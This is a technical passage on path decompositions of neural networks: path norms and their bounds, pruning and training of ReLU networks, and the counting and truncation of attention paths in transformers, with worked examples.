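Larger networks have far too many paths to list. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, has about $10^{53}$ of them by Lebeurrier and colleagues' count. But a single pass through the network is enough. We replace every weight and bias by its absolute value and set every input to 1. No unit can then have a negative input, so ReLU changes nothing, and each path contributes exactly the absolute value of its weight product. For a layered network without biases, with weight matrices $M_1, \dots, M_L$, the pass computes

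$$\mathbf{1}^\top |M_L| \cdots |M_2|\,|M_1|\, \mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and the bars apply to each entry. In the example, this is $1 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 = 5$.

Gonon and colleagues point out that this calculation gives the wrong value if the network has max pooling, because a pooling unit passes on only one of its inputs. In their small counterexample, the pass gives 1 while the path norm is 2. Making each pooling unit sum its inputs during the calculation fixes this.

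### Rescaling

Because $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and divide its outgoing weights by $c$ without changing the network's output. Every path through the unit contains one weight or bias that is multiplied by $c$ and one weight that is divided by $c$, so the product along the path stays the same, and so does the path norm.

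Ordinary weight norms, unlike the path norm, change when a unit's weights are rescaled. In the example, the sum of the squared weights is $4 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 15$. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives $0.1\,\text{ReLU}(20x) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$, which is the same function. The sum of squares rises to about 410, while the path norm is still 5.

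Neyshabur and colleagues show that, in a layered network, the path norm is also the minimum of another measure over all possible rescalings. This measure is the largest sum of the absolute values of any unit's incoming weights, raised to the power of the number of layers of weights. In the example, the best rescaling gives both hidden units an incoming weight of size $\sqrt{5}$. The outgoing weights are then $2/\sqrt{5}$ and $3/\sqrt{5}$, which also add up to $\sqrt{5}$, so the measure equals $(\sqrt{5})^2 = 5$.

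### Slopes, and what happens to signs

The path norm limits how fast the output can change. For a network with one output,

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \lVert w \rVert_{\text{path}} \cdot \max_i |x_i - x'_i| .$$

This is called a Lipschitz bound. While the gates stay the same, the output changes by the sum, over the active paths, of each path's weight product times the change in its input coordinate. This change is at most the sum of the absolute weight products over all paths, times the largest change in any input coordinate. The gates switch finitely many times along a straight line from $x$ to $x'$, so we can apply the bound to each stretch between switches and add up the results.

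For $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(2x) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$, the slope is 2 when $x$ is positive and −3 when it is negative. The largest absolute slope is therefore 3, but the path-norm bound is 5 because it adds the absolute weights of both paths, even though no input activates both.

The bound can also be too high because the contributions of different paths cancel. The function $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$ is zero everywhere, but its two paths have weight products of 1 and −1, so its path norm is 2. For positive $x$, both paths are active and their contributions cancel, so knowing the gates would not improve the bound. With output weights of 1,000 and −1,000, the path norm would be 2,000 and the function would still be zero. Rescaling would not lower the path norm, since it leaves every product unchanged.

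A bound that ignores signs can thus be too large by any factor. A small path norm guarantees that the function is nowhere steep, but a large one may come from either a steep function or large terms that cancel. Finding out which is the case for a trained network requires measuring it.

The path norm still gives a better bound than the common alternative of multiplying the layers' norms. Suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of 0, and another has the reverse. Each path includes a zero weight, so the path norm is zero. But the largest sum of absolute incoming weights in each layer is 1,000, so the product of the layers' norms is a million. Gonon and colleagues prove that the path norm never exceeds this product for a layered network with one output and no biases, and they extend the comparison to more general networks.

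### Generalization bounds

Neyshabur and colleagues wanted to know whether small weights alone can ensure that a network generalizes, meaning that it does about as well on new data as on its training data. They bounded the Rademacher complexity of all networks whose path norm is at most $\phi$, which measures how well such networks could fit random labels. For $m$ training examples with $D$ input coordinates, none larger than $B$ in size, it is at most

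$$2^{d}\, \phi\, B\, \sqrt{\frac{\log(2D)}{m}},$$

where $d$ is the number of layers of weights. The width of the network doesn't appear, so the bound holds even for infinitely wide layers, but it doubles with every additional layer.

They also prove that with $q > 1$, any bound of this kind must depend on the width once a network has more than two layers. We can see why by replacing a hidden unit with 100 copies and dividing their outgoing weights by 100, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Each path through the unit becomes 100 paths, each with a hundredth of the original weight product, so the absolute values of the products still add up to the same amount. But the sum of their squares is 100 times smaller, so with $q = 2$ we could make the norm of any such network as small as we like by adding copies.

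A unit that feeds two later units adds as much to the path norm as two separate copies that each feed one, so penalizing the path norm does not favor reusing features over duplicating them. Neyshabur and colleagues consider this a disadvantage because deep networks should benefit from sharing features.

Later work reduced the dependence on depth. According to Gonon and colleagues, Barron and Klusowski replaced the exponential factor with roughly the square root of the depth for fully connected networks with one output. Gonon and colleagues then proved a bound of similar strength for networks with biases, skip connections, pooling and several outputs, so they could test it on ResNets, which they trained on about 1.27 million ImageNet images.

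For ResNet-18, the bound on the gap between training and test loss is about 0.12 times the path norm. The training loss is typically between 1 and 2, so the bound would be informative only if the path norm were around 10 or less. The path norm of a standard trained ResNet-18 was $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. For the deeper ResNets, it was too large for 32-bit floating-point numbers, which go up to about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

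Part of the reason is the number of paths. A path norm of $10^{30}$ divided among about $10^{53}$ paths gives an average weight product of only about $10^{-23}$. The bound also assumes the worst case, in which a single input activates every path and nothing cancels. Gonon and colleagues suggest using only the paths that are active on typical inputs. They also note that a max-pooling unit with nine inputs activates only a ninth of the paths through it, while the path norm includes them all.

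Setting weights to zero removes every path through them. Gonon and colleagues repeatedly pruned the smallest weights of ResNet-18 and retrained it. After 19 rounds, the path norm had fallen to about $10^{17}$. Over the first 11 rounds, the pruned networks were more accurate than the original. So a network can be accurate without a path norm of $10^{30}$, but even $10^{17}$ is about 16 orders of magnitude too large for the bound to be useful.

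With $q = 2$, the norm of the original ResNet-18 was only about 250, and with $q = 4$ it was below 0.00001. Gonon and colleagues consider bounds based on these norms worth pursuing. Given the copying argument, such bounds would also have to depend on the width.

The path norm could still be useful for comparing networks, even if the bound is far too large. In earlier experiments that Gonon and colleagues cite, it rose and fell with the generalization error, while products of layer norms tended to move in the opposite direction. But the path norm's correlation with the error weakened as networks got deeper. Among the trained ResNets, it also roughly increases with depth, although larger networks often generalize better.

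One could also penalize the path norm during training. *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) bounds the generalization error of networks trained this way, but only those with one hidden layer. It is an open question whether a deep network trained with this penalty could have both good accuracy and an informative bound.

### Changing and pruning weights

The bounds on slopes compare one network's outputs for two inputs. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, compare the outputs of two networks for the same input. If the networks have the same architecture and weights $w$ and $w'$, then

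$$\lVert f_w(x) - f_{w'}(x) \rVert_1 \le \max(1, \max_i |x_i|) \cdot \sum_p \Big| \prod_{e \in p} w_e - \prod_{e \in p} w'_e \Big| ,$$

provided that no weight or bias has opposite signs in the two networks. The left side adds up the absolute differences between the outputs. The sum on the right is the path metric, which is zero if all the path products agree.

The condition on signs is essential. The networks $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $-\text{ReLU}(-x)$ both have a weight product of 1, because $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$, so the path metric between them is zero. But for $x = 1$ the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Pruning always meets the condition because it only sets weights to zero.

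Gonon and colleagues use this to prune networks. They score each weight by the part of the path norm that runs through it and remove the weights with the lowest scores. The total score of the removed weights limits how much the output can change. In $\text{ReLU}(2x) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(-x)$, the weight 1 on the first ReLU's output and the weight −1 inside the second tie under ordinary pruning by size. Their path scores are 2 and 3, and removing the −1 does more damage in the worst case.

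On ResNet-18, pruning by path score gave the same accuracy as pruning by weight size. Each test involved pruning between 10% and 80% of the weights, resetting the others to values from early in training, and retraining. When the trained network was randomly rescaled first, pruning by size removed different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, while pruning by path score removed the same weights as before. Calculating all the scores took 32 milliseconds.

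The practical benefit is therefore protection against rescaling, with no gain in accuracy on an ordinary trained network. The guarantee probably means little at this scale, because the scores are parts of an extremely large path norm.

### Training with paths

Rescaling doesn't change a network's output, but it affects how the network learns. Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1, which are rescaled to 20 and 0.1. The gradient for the incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weight, so it becomes ten times smaller. But the incoming weight is now ten times larger, so its training step would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect as before. The step that ordinary gradient descent takes is therefore 100 times too small for the incoming weight and, by the same reasoning, 100 times too large for the outgoing weight.

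Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) correct for this in *Path-SGD*. With learning rate $\eta$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$, their update for each weight is

$$w_e \leftarrow w_e - \frac{\eta}{\gamma_e} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_e}, \qquad \gamma_e = \sum_{p \ni e}\; \prod_{e' \in p,\; e' \ne e} w_{e'}^2 .$$

The divisor $\gamma_e$ is the sum, over all paths through the weight, of the squared product of the other weights on the path. For the incoming weight in the example, it falls from 1 to 0.01. Dividing a gradient ten times smaller by a divisor 100 times smaller gives a step ten times larger, as required. One forward and one backward pass give all the divisors, so the extra computation per batch is about that of one more training example.

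Neyshabur and colleagues compared Path-SGD with ordinary gradient descent and AdaGrad on four image datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units each. When they strongly rescaled randomly chosen units before training, the other two methods did much worse, but Path-SGD's learning curves did not change. Without this rescaling, Path-SGD often learned faster and sometimes reached a lower test error, although ordinary gradient descent generalized slightly better on CIFAR-100. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) extends Path-SGD to networks that reuse weights.

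Lebeurrier and colleagues keep the standard training method but rescale the network before training. Their method, PathCond, aims to choose a scaling where a small gradient step on the weights changes the path products nearly as gradient descent on the products themselves would. For example, if $w = 0$ in the neuron $u\,\text{ReLU}(vx + w)$, a gradient step changes the product $uv$ at a rate proportional to $u^2 + v^2$ and the product $uw$ at a rate proportional to $u^2$. With $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, the rates are 5 and 1. Rescaling to $u = 2$ and $v = 1$ leaves the neuron's function unchanged but makes the rates much more even, at 5 and 4.

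On CIFAR-10, networks rescaled by PathCond reached the same accuracy as ordinary ones in two-thirds as many epochs. In the experiments, the rescaling never made training worse. PathCond doesn't need to list the paths, because one forward and one backward pass give the quantities it needs.

Training can't adjust the path products one at a time. For almost all weights, the number of independent directions in which small weight changes can move the path products equals the number of weights, including biases, minus the number of hidden units. The subtracted directions are the rescalings, one for each hidden unit, which leave every product unchanged. *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (Verbockhaven, 2026) gives a simpler proof of this earlier result.

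For example, a network without biases that has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output has 18 weights and 18 paths. Its path products can vary in only $18 - 6 = 12$ independent directions. In ResNet-18, about 12 million weights determine roughly $10^{53}$ path products, so changing the product of one path nearly always changes many others.

### Which architectures the theory covers

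The most general versions, by Gonon and colleagues, cover any loop-free network built from ReLUs, linear steps and pooling. Such networks can have fully connected and convolutional layers, skip connections, and batch normalization, which uses fixed averages after training. They include standard image networks such as ResNets, VGGs, U-Nets and AlexNet. Networks with smooth activation functions such as Swish aren't covered, because scaling the input of these functions doesn't scale the output by the same factor, although parts of the proofs might carry over.

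None of these versions includes softmax attention. Both papers by Gonon and colleagues explicitly exclude it, and the 2026 work by Verbockhaven and by Lebeurrier and colleagues covers only ReLU networks. A softmax at the end of a network isn't a problem, because one can treat it as part of the loss. But a softmax inside the network produces attention weights that vary continuously with the input, so the output isn't a fixed linear function of the path products, even among very similar inputs. Layer normalization causes the same problem because its divisor depends on the input.

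The theory applies to a transformer's MLP on its own if the MLP uses ReLU. For a whole attention-only transformer, one could freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales and add up the absolute values of the path products, but this would bound only how strongly the frozen model responds to a change in its input. The real model may respond more strongly because its attention patterns also change.

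## How the number of paths grows with depth

Paths through whole attention heads are much coarser than paths through single ReLU units, but a transformer still has too many of them to list. We start with an attention-only model with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and frozen attention patterns.

### Counting by order

Without skip connections, every path goes through exactly one head in each of the $L$ layers. Each layer has $H$ heads and any combination is possible, so there are $H^L$ paths. Skip connections add one more option in each layer, which makes $(1+H)^L$ paths.

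To count the paths of order $l$, we choose the $l$ layers in which the path goes through a head, and then one of the $H$ heads in each:

$$N_l = \binom{L}{l} H^l .$$

Dong and colleagues give the same formula. By the binomial theorem, the $N_l$ for all orders add up to $(1+H)^L$ again. For two layers of 12 heads, that is the 169 tables counted earlier.

An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the same numbers as in GPT-2 Small, has $13^{12}$ or about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ paths:

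| Order | Number of paths | Share of all paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 144 | |
| 2 | 9,504 | |
| 3 | 380,160 | below 0.001% |
| 4 to 8 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.0% |
| 9 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 4.9% |
| 10 | 4.1 × 10¹² | 17.5% |
| 11 | 8.9 × 10¹² | 38.3% |
| 12 | 8.9 × 10¹² | 38.3% |

About three quarters of the paths go through 11 or 12 heads. Orders 11 and 12 have the same number of paths because this model has as many layers as heads per layer. Without skip connections, there would be $12^{12}$ paths, all of order 12. Skip connections add all the shorter paths, but this makes the total only 2.6 times as large.

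The number of paths of a fixed order grows much more slowly with depth than the total does. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the number of heads grows linearly with the number of layers, the number of two-head combinations quadratically, and the number of three-head combinations cubically. Doubling the depth from 12 to 24 layers increases the number of order-two paths from 9,504 to 39,744, while the total rises to about $5 \times 10^{26}$, the square of its previous value.

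Elhage and colleagues see a possible benefit in this growth. An ordinary head has 64 or more dimensions for copying information, more than it needs for a small task such as checking whether a text is in the past tense. Virtual heads could do such tasks without taking up a whole head. But training can't adjust them independently, since all 9,504 two-head combinations are built from the same 144 heads.

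### Most paths are long, whatever the model has learned

A randomly chosen path skips each layer with probability $1/(1+H)$, where $H$ is the number of heads per layer. In a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, a path skips 0.9 layers on average. With more heads per layer, long paths make up a larger share of all paths.

Dong and colleagues plotted this distribution for several models. GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads, had the most extreme distribution, while the smaller models DistilBERT and MobileBERT had some of the most varied path lengths. Dong and colleagues suggest that models with mostly long paths may be less efficient, and note that much smaller models had matched GPT-3's performance. This is weak evidence, because the distribution depends only on $L$ and $H$. It is the same before and after training, so it doesn't show which paths a model relies on.

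The number of paths of a given order may say little about how much they contribute to the output. Suppose a model has a stream of width 1 and 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head attends only to its own position and multiplies what it reads by 0.01. A path of order $l$ then contributes $0.01^l$ times the input, and the output is $(1 + 12 \times 0.01)^{12} \approx 3.9$ times the input. The 9,649 paths of order two or less supply 87% of the output, while the 18 trillion paths of order 11 or 12 supply less than a billionth. If each head multiplied by 1 instead, the number of paths would be the same, but every path would contribute equally, and those of order 11 or 12 would supply about three quarters of the output.

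### What counts as one path

The number of paths also depends on how finely we divide the model. The table shows several ways to count them with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In the rows with MLPs, each layer has one MLP with 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 Small.

| What we tell apart | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| Whole attention layers | 4,096 |
| Heads | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| Heads, with each MLP as a new starting point | 2.5 × 10¹³ |
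| Heads, with each MLP either entered or skipped | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Heads and token positions, ending at the last of 1,024 tokens | 2.7 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Heads and single MLP neurons | 1.7 × 10⁵⁵ |

Chen and colleagues treat whole layers as units. A path either passes through each layer or skips it, so a 12-layer model has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ paths. If the layers $\gamma_\ell$ are nonlinear, the output doesn't split into a sum over these paths, but its derivative does. By the chain rule, the derivative is a product of factors $\text{Id} + D\gamma_\ell$, one for each layer, which expands into $2^L$ terms. Chen and colleagues point out that the "gradient paths" in Veit and colleagues' work on image networks are exactly these terms, which sum to the derivative rather than the output.

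MLPs add very little to the count if a path may start at an MLP but not pass through one. Each layer then multiplies the number of paths by 13 and adds one new starting point, so the total is

$$13^{12} + 13^{11} + \dots + 13 + 1,$$

which is only about 8% more than without MLPs. If paths may also go through the MLPs, each layer offers $13 \times 2 = 26$ options, though the output is then no longer a sum over the paths.

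Counting single neurons replaces the factor of 2 with 3,073, one for each neuron plus one for skipping the MLP. This makes the number of paths depend on the model's width. Counting only heads avoids that dependence because each path's matrices combine into one table, however wide the stream is.

To count the sequences of token positions a path can take, suppose a path of order $l$ ends at the last of $n$ tokens. Each head reads from the same position or an earlier one, so there are $\binom{n+l-1}{l}$ possible sequences. For a path through two heads and a context of 1,024 tokens, that is 524,800. The usual expansion doesn't list these sequences separately because the product $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ already sums over the intermediate positions.

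Each coarse path is a sum of finer ones, so the choice of units changes how many terms we split the output into, but not the output itself.

### Query and key paths

The counts so far take the attention patterns as given. To explain the patterns too, we have to count the paths into each head's queries and keys.

Expanding the attention scores takes the least computation if each head's scores are expanded once and reused wherever that head appears. A head in layer $\ell$ can receive $13^{\ell-1}$ paths on the query side and as many on the key side, so its scores have $13^{2(\ell-1)}$ terms. In layer 12, that is about $3 \times 10^{24}$ terms for each head. This is far more than the number of paths to the logits, but the growth is still exponential, by a factor of 169 per layer.

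In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) count this way when they rewrite small transformers as programs. Each program has a variable for each path and a line for each pair of query and key variables. A model with four layers of four heads becomes a program of 16.2 million lines, of which, by their counting rule, 99.8% are query-key pairs.

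The number grows much faster if we don't reuse anything. A full account of one route would then say, for every head on it, which paths supplied the query, the key and the value. The heads on those paths have queries and keys of their own, which need the same treatment, and so on back to the embedding. Let $T_\ell$ be the number of such nested routes after $\ell$ layers. A route either skips the next layer or goes through one of its $H$ heads, with any earlier route in each of the three inputs:

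$$T_\ell = T_{\ell-1} + H\,T_{\ell-1}^3, \qquad T_0 = 1 .$$

With one head per layer, this gives $T_1 = 2$ and $T_2 = 2 + 8 = 10$, the ten terms in Taylor's version of the two-layer expansion. With 12 heads per layer, the numbers are:

| Layers | Paths with frozen patterns | Nested routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 169 | 26,377 |
| 3 | 2,197 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | 28,561 | 1.3 × 10⁴⁴ |

The number of paths $T_\ell$ grows faster than exponentially with depth, because layer $\ell$ multiplies the total by $1 + H\,T_{\ell-1}^2$, and this factor grows with every layer. The number of digits in $T_\ell$ roughly triples with each layer and reaches about 293,000 after 12 layers.

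The output would be a sum over these routes if the heads used the raw scores as attention weights instead of applying a softmax to them. Each layer would then multiply three copies of the stream together, and after $L$ layers the output would be a polynomial of degree $3^L$ in the embeddings.

The same $3^L$ appears in Dong and colleagues' proof that attention without skip connections or MLPs makes all positions alike. They bound how far the vectors at different positions are from being identical. Each layer's bound is proportional to the cube of the previous layer's, so after $L$ layers the bound contains the original distance raised to the power $3^L$. The cube appears because differences between positions enter through the query, the key and the value.

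Chen and colleagues also mention "(super-)exponential" growth, but for a different reason. Their algorithm produces $2^L$ paths, each a polynomial that can be split further by degree to separate the interactions between layers. They say this further splitting hints at super-exponential growth, but they leave the question to future work. They don't derive a count or consider queries and keys.

Splitting by degree alone would multiply the number of paths by at most a constant factor per layer, because a polynomial of fixed degree $k$ has at most $k+1$ parts of different degree. The number grows faster than exponentially only if we also multiply out the products and list every combination of earlier paths. Then $N$ inputs to a quadratic layer give about $N^2$ terms, as with the bilinear MLPs, and nested attention gives about $N^3$.

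### Edges and paths

Instead of listing paths, one can list edges, which are direct connections from one component's output to a later component's input. Because every layer reads the same running sum, each component has an edge to every component in a later layer. Elhage and colleagues describe these connections as "virtual weights", the product of the earlier component's output matrix and the later component's input matrix.

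The number of edges grows only with the square of the number of components. The attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 edges between heads. Another 144 run from the embedding to the heads, 144 from the heads to the unembedding, and one directly from the embedding to the unembedding. The total is 9,793 edges, compared with 23 trillion paths. If we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately, there are 29,089 edges.

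A path is a chain of edges, so even a small set of edges can form a vast number of paths. Suppose we keep two heads in each layer and all the edges between the parts that remain. That leaves 313 edges, about 3% of the total, but they still form $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ paths. A diagram of these edges would be compact, but it wouldn't show which of the paths carry the signal.

Edges also can't describe every set of paths. Suppose a head $b$ reads from two earlier heads, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two later heads, $c_1$ and $c_2$, read from $b$. If only the paths $a_1 \to b \to c_1$ and $a_2 \to b \to c_2$ matter, we need all four edges to include them, but those edges also form $a_1 \to b \to c_2$ and $a_2 \to b \to c_1$. Similarly, Huang and colleagues point out that a single component in a circuit (a small subnetwork that researchers extract to explain a behaviour) can combine many of their path variables,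 which makes the component harder to interpret.

For the same reason, removing a component is an imprecise test of any one path. Each head lies on a thirteenth of all paths, or about 1.8 trillion. Removing only the edge between a head in layer 6 and a head in layer 7 still removes 138 billion paths.

### Why running the model is cheap

The growing number of paths does not make the model slow to run. To calculate $(1+a)(1+b)$, we can add within each bracket and then multiply, without writing out the four terms. With 12 brackets of 13 numbers each, this takes 144 additions and 11 multiplications. Multiplying everything out first would give 23 trillion terms.

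In the forward pass, the residual stream after 11 layers is a sum of 1.8 trillion path terms, but it is stored as a single vector at each position. When a head in layer 12 applies its value matrix to this vector, it processes all the terms at once because the matrix is linear. The model therefore runs each of its 144 heads only once, and all the paths through a head share that calculation.

Listing the paths separately loses this sharing. If each term were a vector of 768 numbers in 32-bit precision, storing all the terms at one token position would take about 72 petabytes, while the residual stream takes 3 kilobytes. Elhage and colleagues say that running a transformer in its expanded form would be "horribly slow", and exponentially worse for deeper models.

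Some totals over paths still take little computation. To get the combined contribution of all paths of each order, we can keep a separate running sum for each order. A head's output from the order-two sum, for example, is added to the order-three sum. A 12-layer model needs 13 sums instead of one. Similarly, we can compute the path norm of a ReLU network in a single pass by replacing each weight with its absolute value.

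That shortcut doesn't work for the sum of the absolute contributions of paths through whole heads. A path's contribution to a logit comes from a product of matrices, and the positive and negative terms inside that product can partly cancel, so we can't get the contribution's absolute value by taking absolute values at each layer.

Finding the most important paths doesn't always require listing them all. Huang and colleagues remove lines in groups before writing out their full program, and *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) describes a search for the strongest paths whose running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of paths requested.

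## Cutting the expansion off by path order

An obvious way to deal with trillions of paths is to keep only the short ones. Whether this works depends on how much the long paths contribute to the output. For attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues devised an algorithm that measures this contribution without listing any paths.

### Removing all paths above a given order

Ablating a head removes its short and long paths together, so the algorithm instead runs the whole model several times on the same text:

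1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the recorded patterns. Each head calculates its output, but we save this output instead of adding it to the residual stream.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Each head calculates and saves a new output, but adds the one saved in the previous run.
4. Repeat step 3 as often as needed.

In step 2, the stream contains only the embeddings, so the logits come from the direct path alone. Every head, even in the last layer, reads only the embeddings, so its saved output contains no path through any other head. Adding these outputs in step 3 gives all paths of order zero and one. In that run, each head reads the embeddings plus the saved outputs of earlier heads, so its new output contains paths through one or two heads. Each repetition raises the highest order by one. A 12-layer model has no paths above order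 12, so 14 runs give the result for every possible cutoff.

In the worked two-layer example, the embeddings are 1 and 2, the first head copies three times the first embedding to both positions, and the second head averages the two positions and multiplies by −1. At position two, the runs after the recording give:

| Orders included | First head adds | Second head adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
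| 0 | nothing | nothing | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 to 2 | 3 | −4.5 | 0.5 |

In the first of these runs, the second head averages the embeddings and saves −1.5. In the next run, it reads a stream of 4 and 5 and saves −4.5, but still adds the old −1.5. The −4.5 enters the stream only in the last run, which matches the full model.

Stopping at order one gives 3.5, while the true output is 0.5. The direct path alone gives 2, which is closer. Including more orders can therefore make the approximation worse. This happens here because the omitted virtual head cancels the first head's contribution.

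If the model has layer normalization, we also have to freeze the divisors, as before. MLPs are a bigger problem, because dropping terms from the residual stream can completely change an MLP's output.

### Results for a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues used the algorithm to check their decision to ignore virtual heads. No single virtual head had looked important, but together they might still have mattered. After each run, they recorded the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The drop from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the newly added order.

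The second-order terms had a small marginal effect. Among the first-order terms, those from second-layer heads mattered most. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" therefore recommends studying the direct path and the single heads of this model first, especially the heads in the second layer.

A small change in loss doesn't prove that the shortened model behaves like the original. Suppose the output in the worked example is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of the only alternative. The loss is then 0.13 with the direct path, 0.03 with orders zero and one, and 0.47 with the full model. Cutting at order one gives the lowest loss, even though its output is further from the full model's than the direct path's output is. To check the approximation, one should also compare the logits.

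The result also doesn't measure query and key composition, because every run uses attention patterns from the full model. The algorithm counts an induction head's copying as a path through one head, even though that head relies on a previous-token head. This may partly explain why the second-layer heads mattered so much. Elhage and colleagues point out that variants of the algorithm could isolate query or key composition.

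This test can miss most of the interaction between layers, even in a small model. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trained tiny models on sequences that contain two names and then repeat one of them, and the model has to output the other name. A model with one layer and one head gave each name a probability of about 0.5. In a model with two layers and one head per layer, the layers interacted mainly through queries and keys. Removing the virtual head from such a model would leave most of this interaction in place, so one might wrongly conclude that the layers worked separately.

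Larger models may also differ. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads may matter much more there.

### Why long paths might carry little information

There is also a theoretical reason to expect long paths to contribute little. Each head averages over positions, and repeated averaging can make all positions alike.

The theorem by Dong and colleagues mentioned earlier makes this precise for attention layers without skip connections or MLPs. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each position. Its distance from having identical rows is the size of

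$$\text{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top,$$

where $x$ is the shared row that makes the difference smallest. After $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, the output $X_L$ satisfies

$$\lVert \text{res}(X_L) \rVert \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert \text{res}(X) \rVert^{3^L}.$$

Here the size of any head's QK matrix times the size of its OV matrix is at most $\beta$. The norm on both sides is the square root of the product of two standard matrix norms.

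If the fraction in brackets is 1 and the initial distance is 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two, and less than 0.00000001 after three. This convergence is doubly exponential because the exponent grows exponentially with depth.

For the proof, we write each row of $X$ as a shared vector plus a difference, so that $X = \mathbf{1}x^\top + R$, where the rows of $R$ are the differences. Multiplying out the attention scores gives four terms. Two are the same for every position a head could attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. A third depends only on the position attended to, and by itself would make every row of the attention pattern identical. Only the fourth, $R\,W_{QK}R^\top$, can make the rows of the pattern differ, and it is small when $R$ is small because it contains $R$ twice.

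If all positions used the same attention weights, they would all receive the same average. The difference between two positions' averages is therefore limited by the product of the difference in their weights and the differences among the vectors the head averages. The vector differences contribute a third factor of $R$, so each layer roughly cubes the distance.

The guarantee holds only if the positions start out similar enough. With an initial distance of 2 instead of 0.5, the bound grows to 8 and then 512. One step of the proof also replaces $e^x$ with $1 + 2x$, which is an upper bound only for $x$ between 0 and about 1.26, so differences between scores have to be small too.

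In experiments, collapse was more common than the theorem guarantees. Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three older language models, and ran them on excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. In all three, the representations at different positions quickly became nearly identical. MLPs can slow the collapse in theory, but they didn't seem to help in these experiments. This is weak evidence about MLPs, because the models were trained with skip connections.

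### What skip connections change

Real transformers have skip connections, and the theorem no longer predicts collapse when these are included. Dong and colleagues derive an upper bound for this case as well, but call it "vacuously large". The bound is the largest of several terms, one of which is $(2H)^L$ times the initial distance. With 12 layers of 12 heads, that factor is about $4 \times 10^{16}$, so the bound allows the positions to become vastly more different.

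The direct path also carries the original differences between positions to the output unchanged. For example, if every value matrix is zero, the attention layers add nothing and the final stream equals the embeddings at any depth. More generally, Dong and colleagues show that infinitely many choices of weights keep the positions at least as different as they were.

They still apply the theorem to single paths. A path through many heads resembles a deep network with one head per layer and no skip connections, so they infer that the path's output should collapse and that the model must rely on short paths. This argument has two gaps.

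The theorem's doubly exponential rate comes from heads that recalculate their patterns from increasingly similar vectors. A long path in a real model uses patterns from the full stream, where skip connections can keep the vectors different, so only the ordinary effect of repeated averaging remains. In the worked example, position two puts half its attention on itself in the second head's pattern. Applying that pattern ten times leaves about 0.1% of the weight on position two itself, which is only exponential decay. Sharp patterns may not average at all. For example, two previous-token heads in a row attend two tokens back, and positions in the middle of the text remain as distinct as before.

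Identical rows can also be large. The virtual head in the worked example has collapsed completely, since it attends to the first token from both positions. It still writes −3 at each, as large a contribution as any in the expansion. Such a path can't distinguish the positions, but it can strongly affect the prediction.

### Testing paths by length

Dong and colleagues therefore also tested paths of different lengths in trained models. They used three tasks:

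| Task | Model | Accuracy of length-one paths |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize random yes/no labels for the tokens of 500 sentences | 6 layers, 2 heads each | above 0.8 |
| Sort eight letters alphabetically | 6 layers, 2 heads each | above 0.6 |
| Decide which of ten points lie on the outer boundary (convex hull) | 6 layers, 3 heads each | above 0.65 |

The researchers trained each model normally, with all its paths. They then chose a random set of paths of the same length, added up their outputs, normalized the sum, and made predictions from that alone. They repeated this five times for each of several set sizes.

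Accuracy fell as the paths got longer, and long paths did little better than guessing. The direct path was also useless, probably because it can't compare positions. Dong and colleagues conclude that transformers rely almost exclusively on short paths.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that long paths don't predict well by themselves. Suppose one path adds (3, 4, 0) to the logits of three tokens and another adds (3, 0, 4), and the first token is correct. Each path alone picks a wrong token, but their sum is (6, 4, 4), which picks the correct one. Both paths would look useless in a test that scores subsets of paths separately, as would a long path that only corrects an error made by short ones.

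The random sampling may also favour short paths. A model with six layers of two heads has 12 paths of order one and 240 of order four, so samples of equal size include a much larger share of the short paths. If the long paths work only as a group, a small sample would include only part of that group.

Normalizing the sum enlarges small outputs, so the long paths did badly because of the direction of their combined output, not its size.

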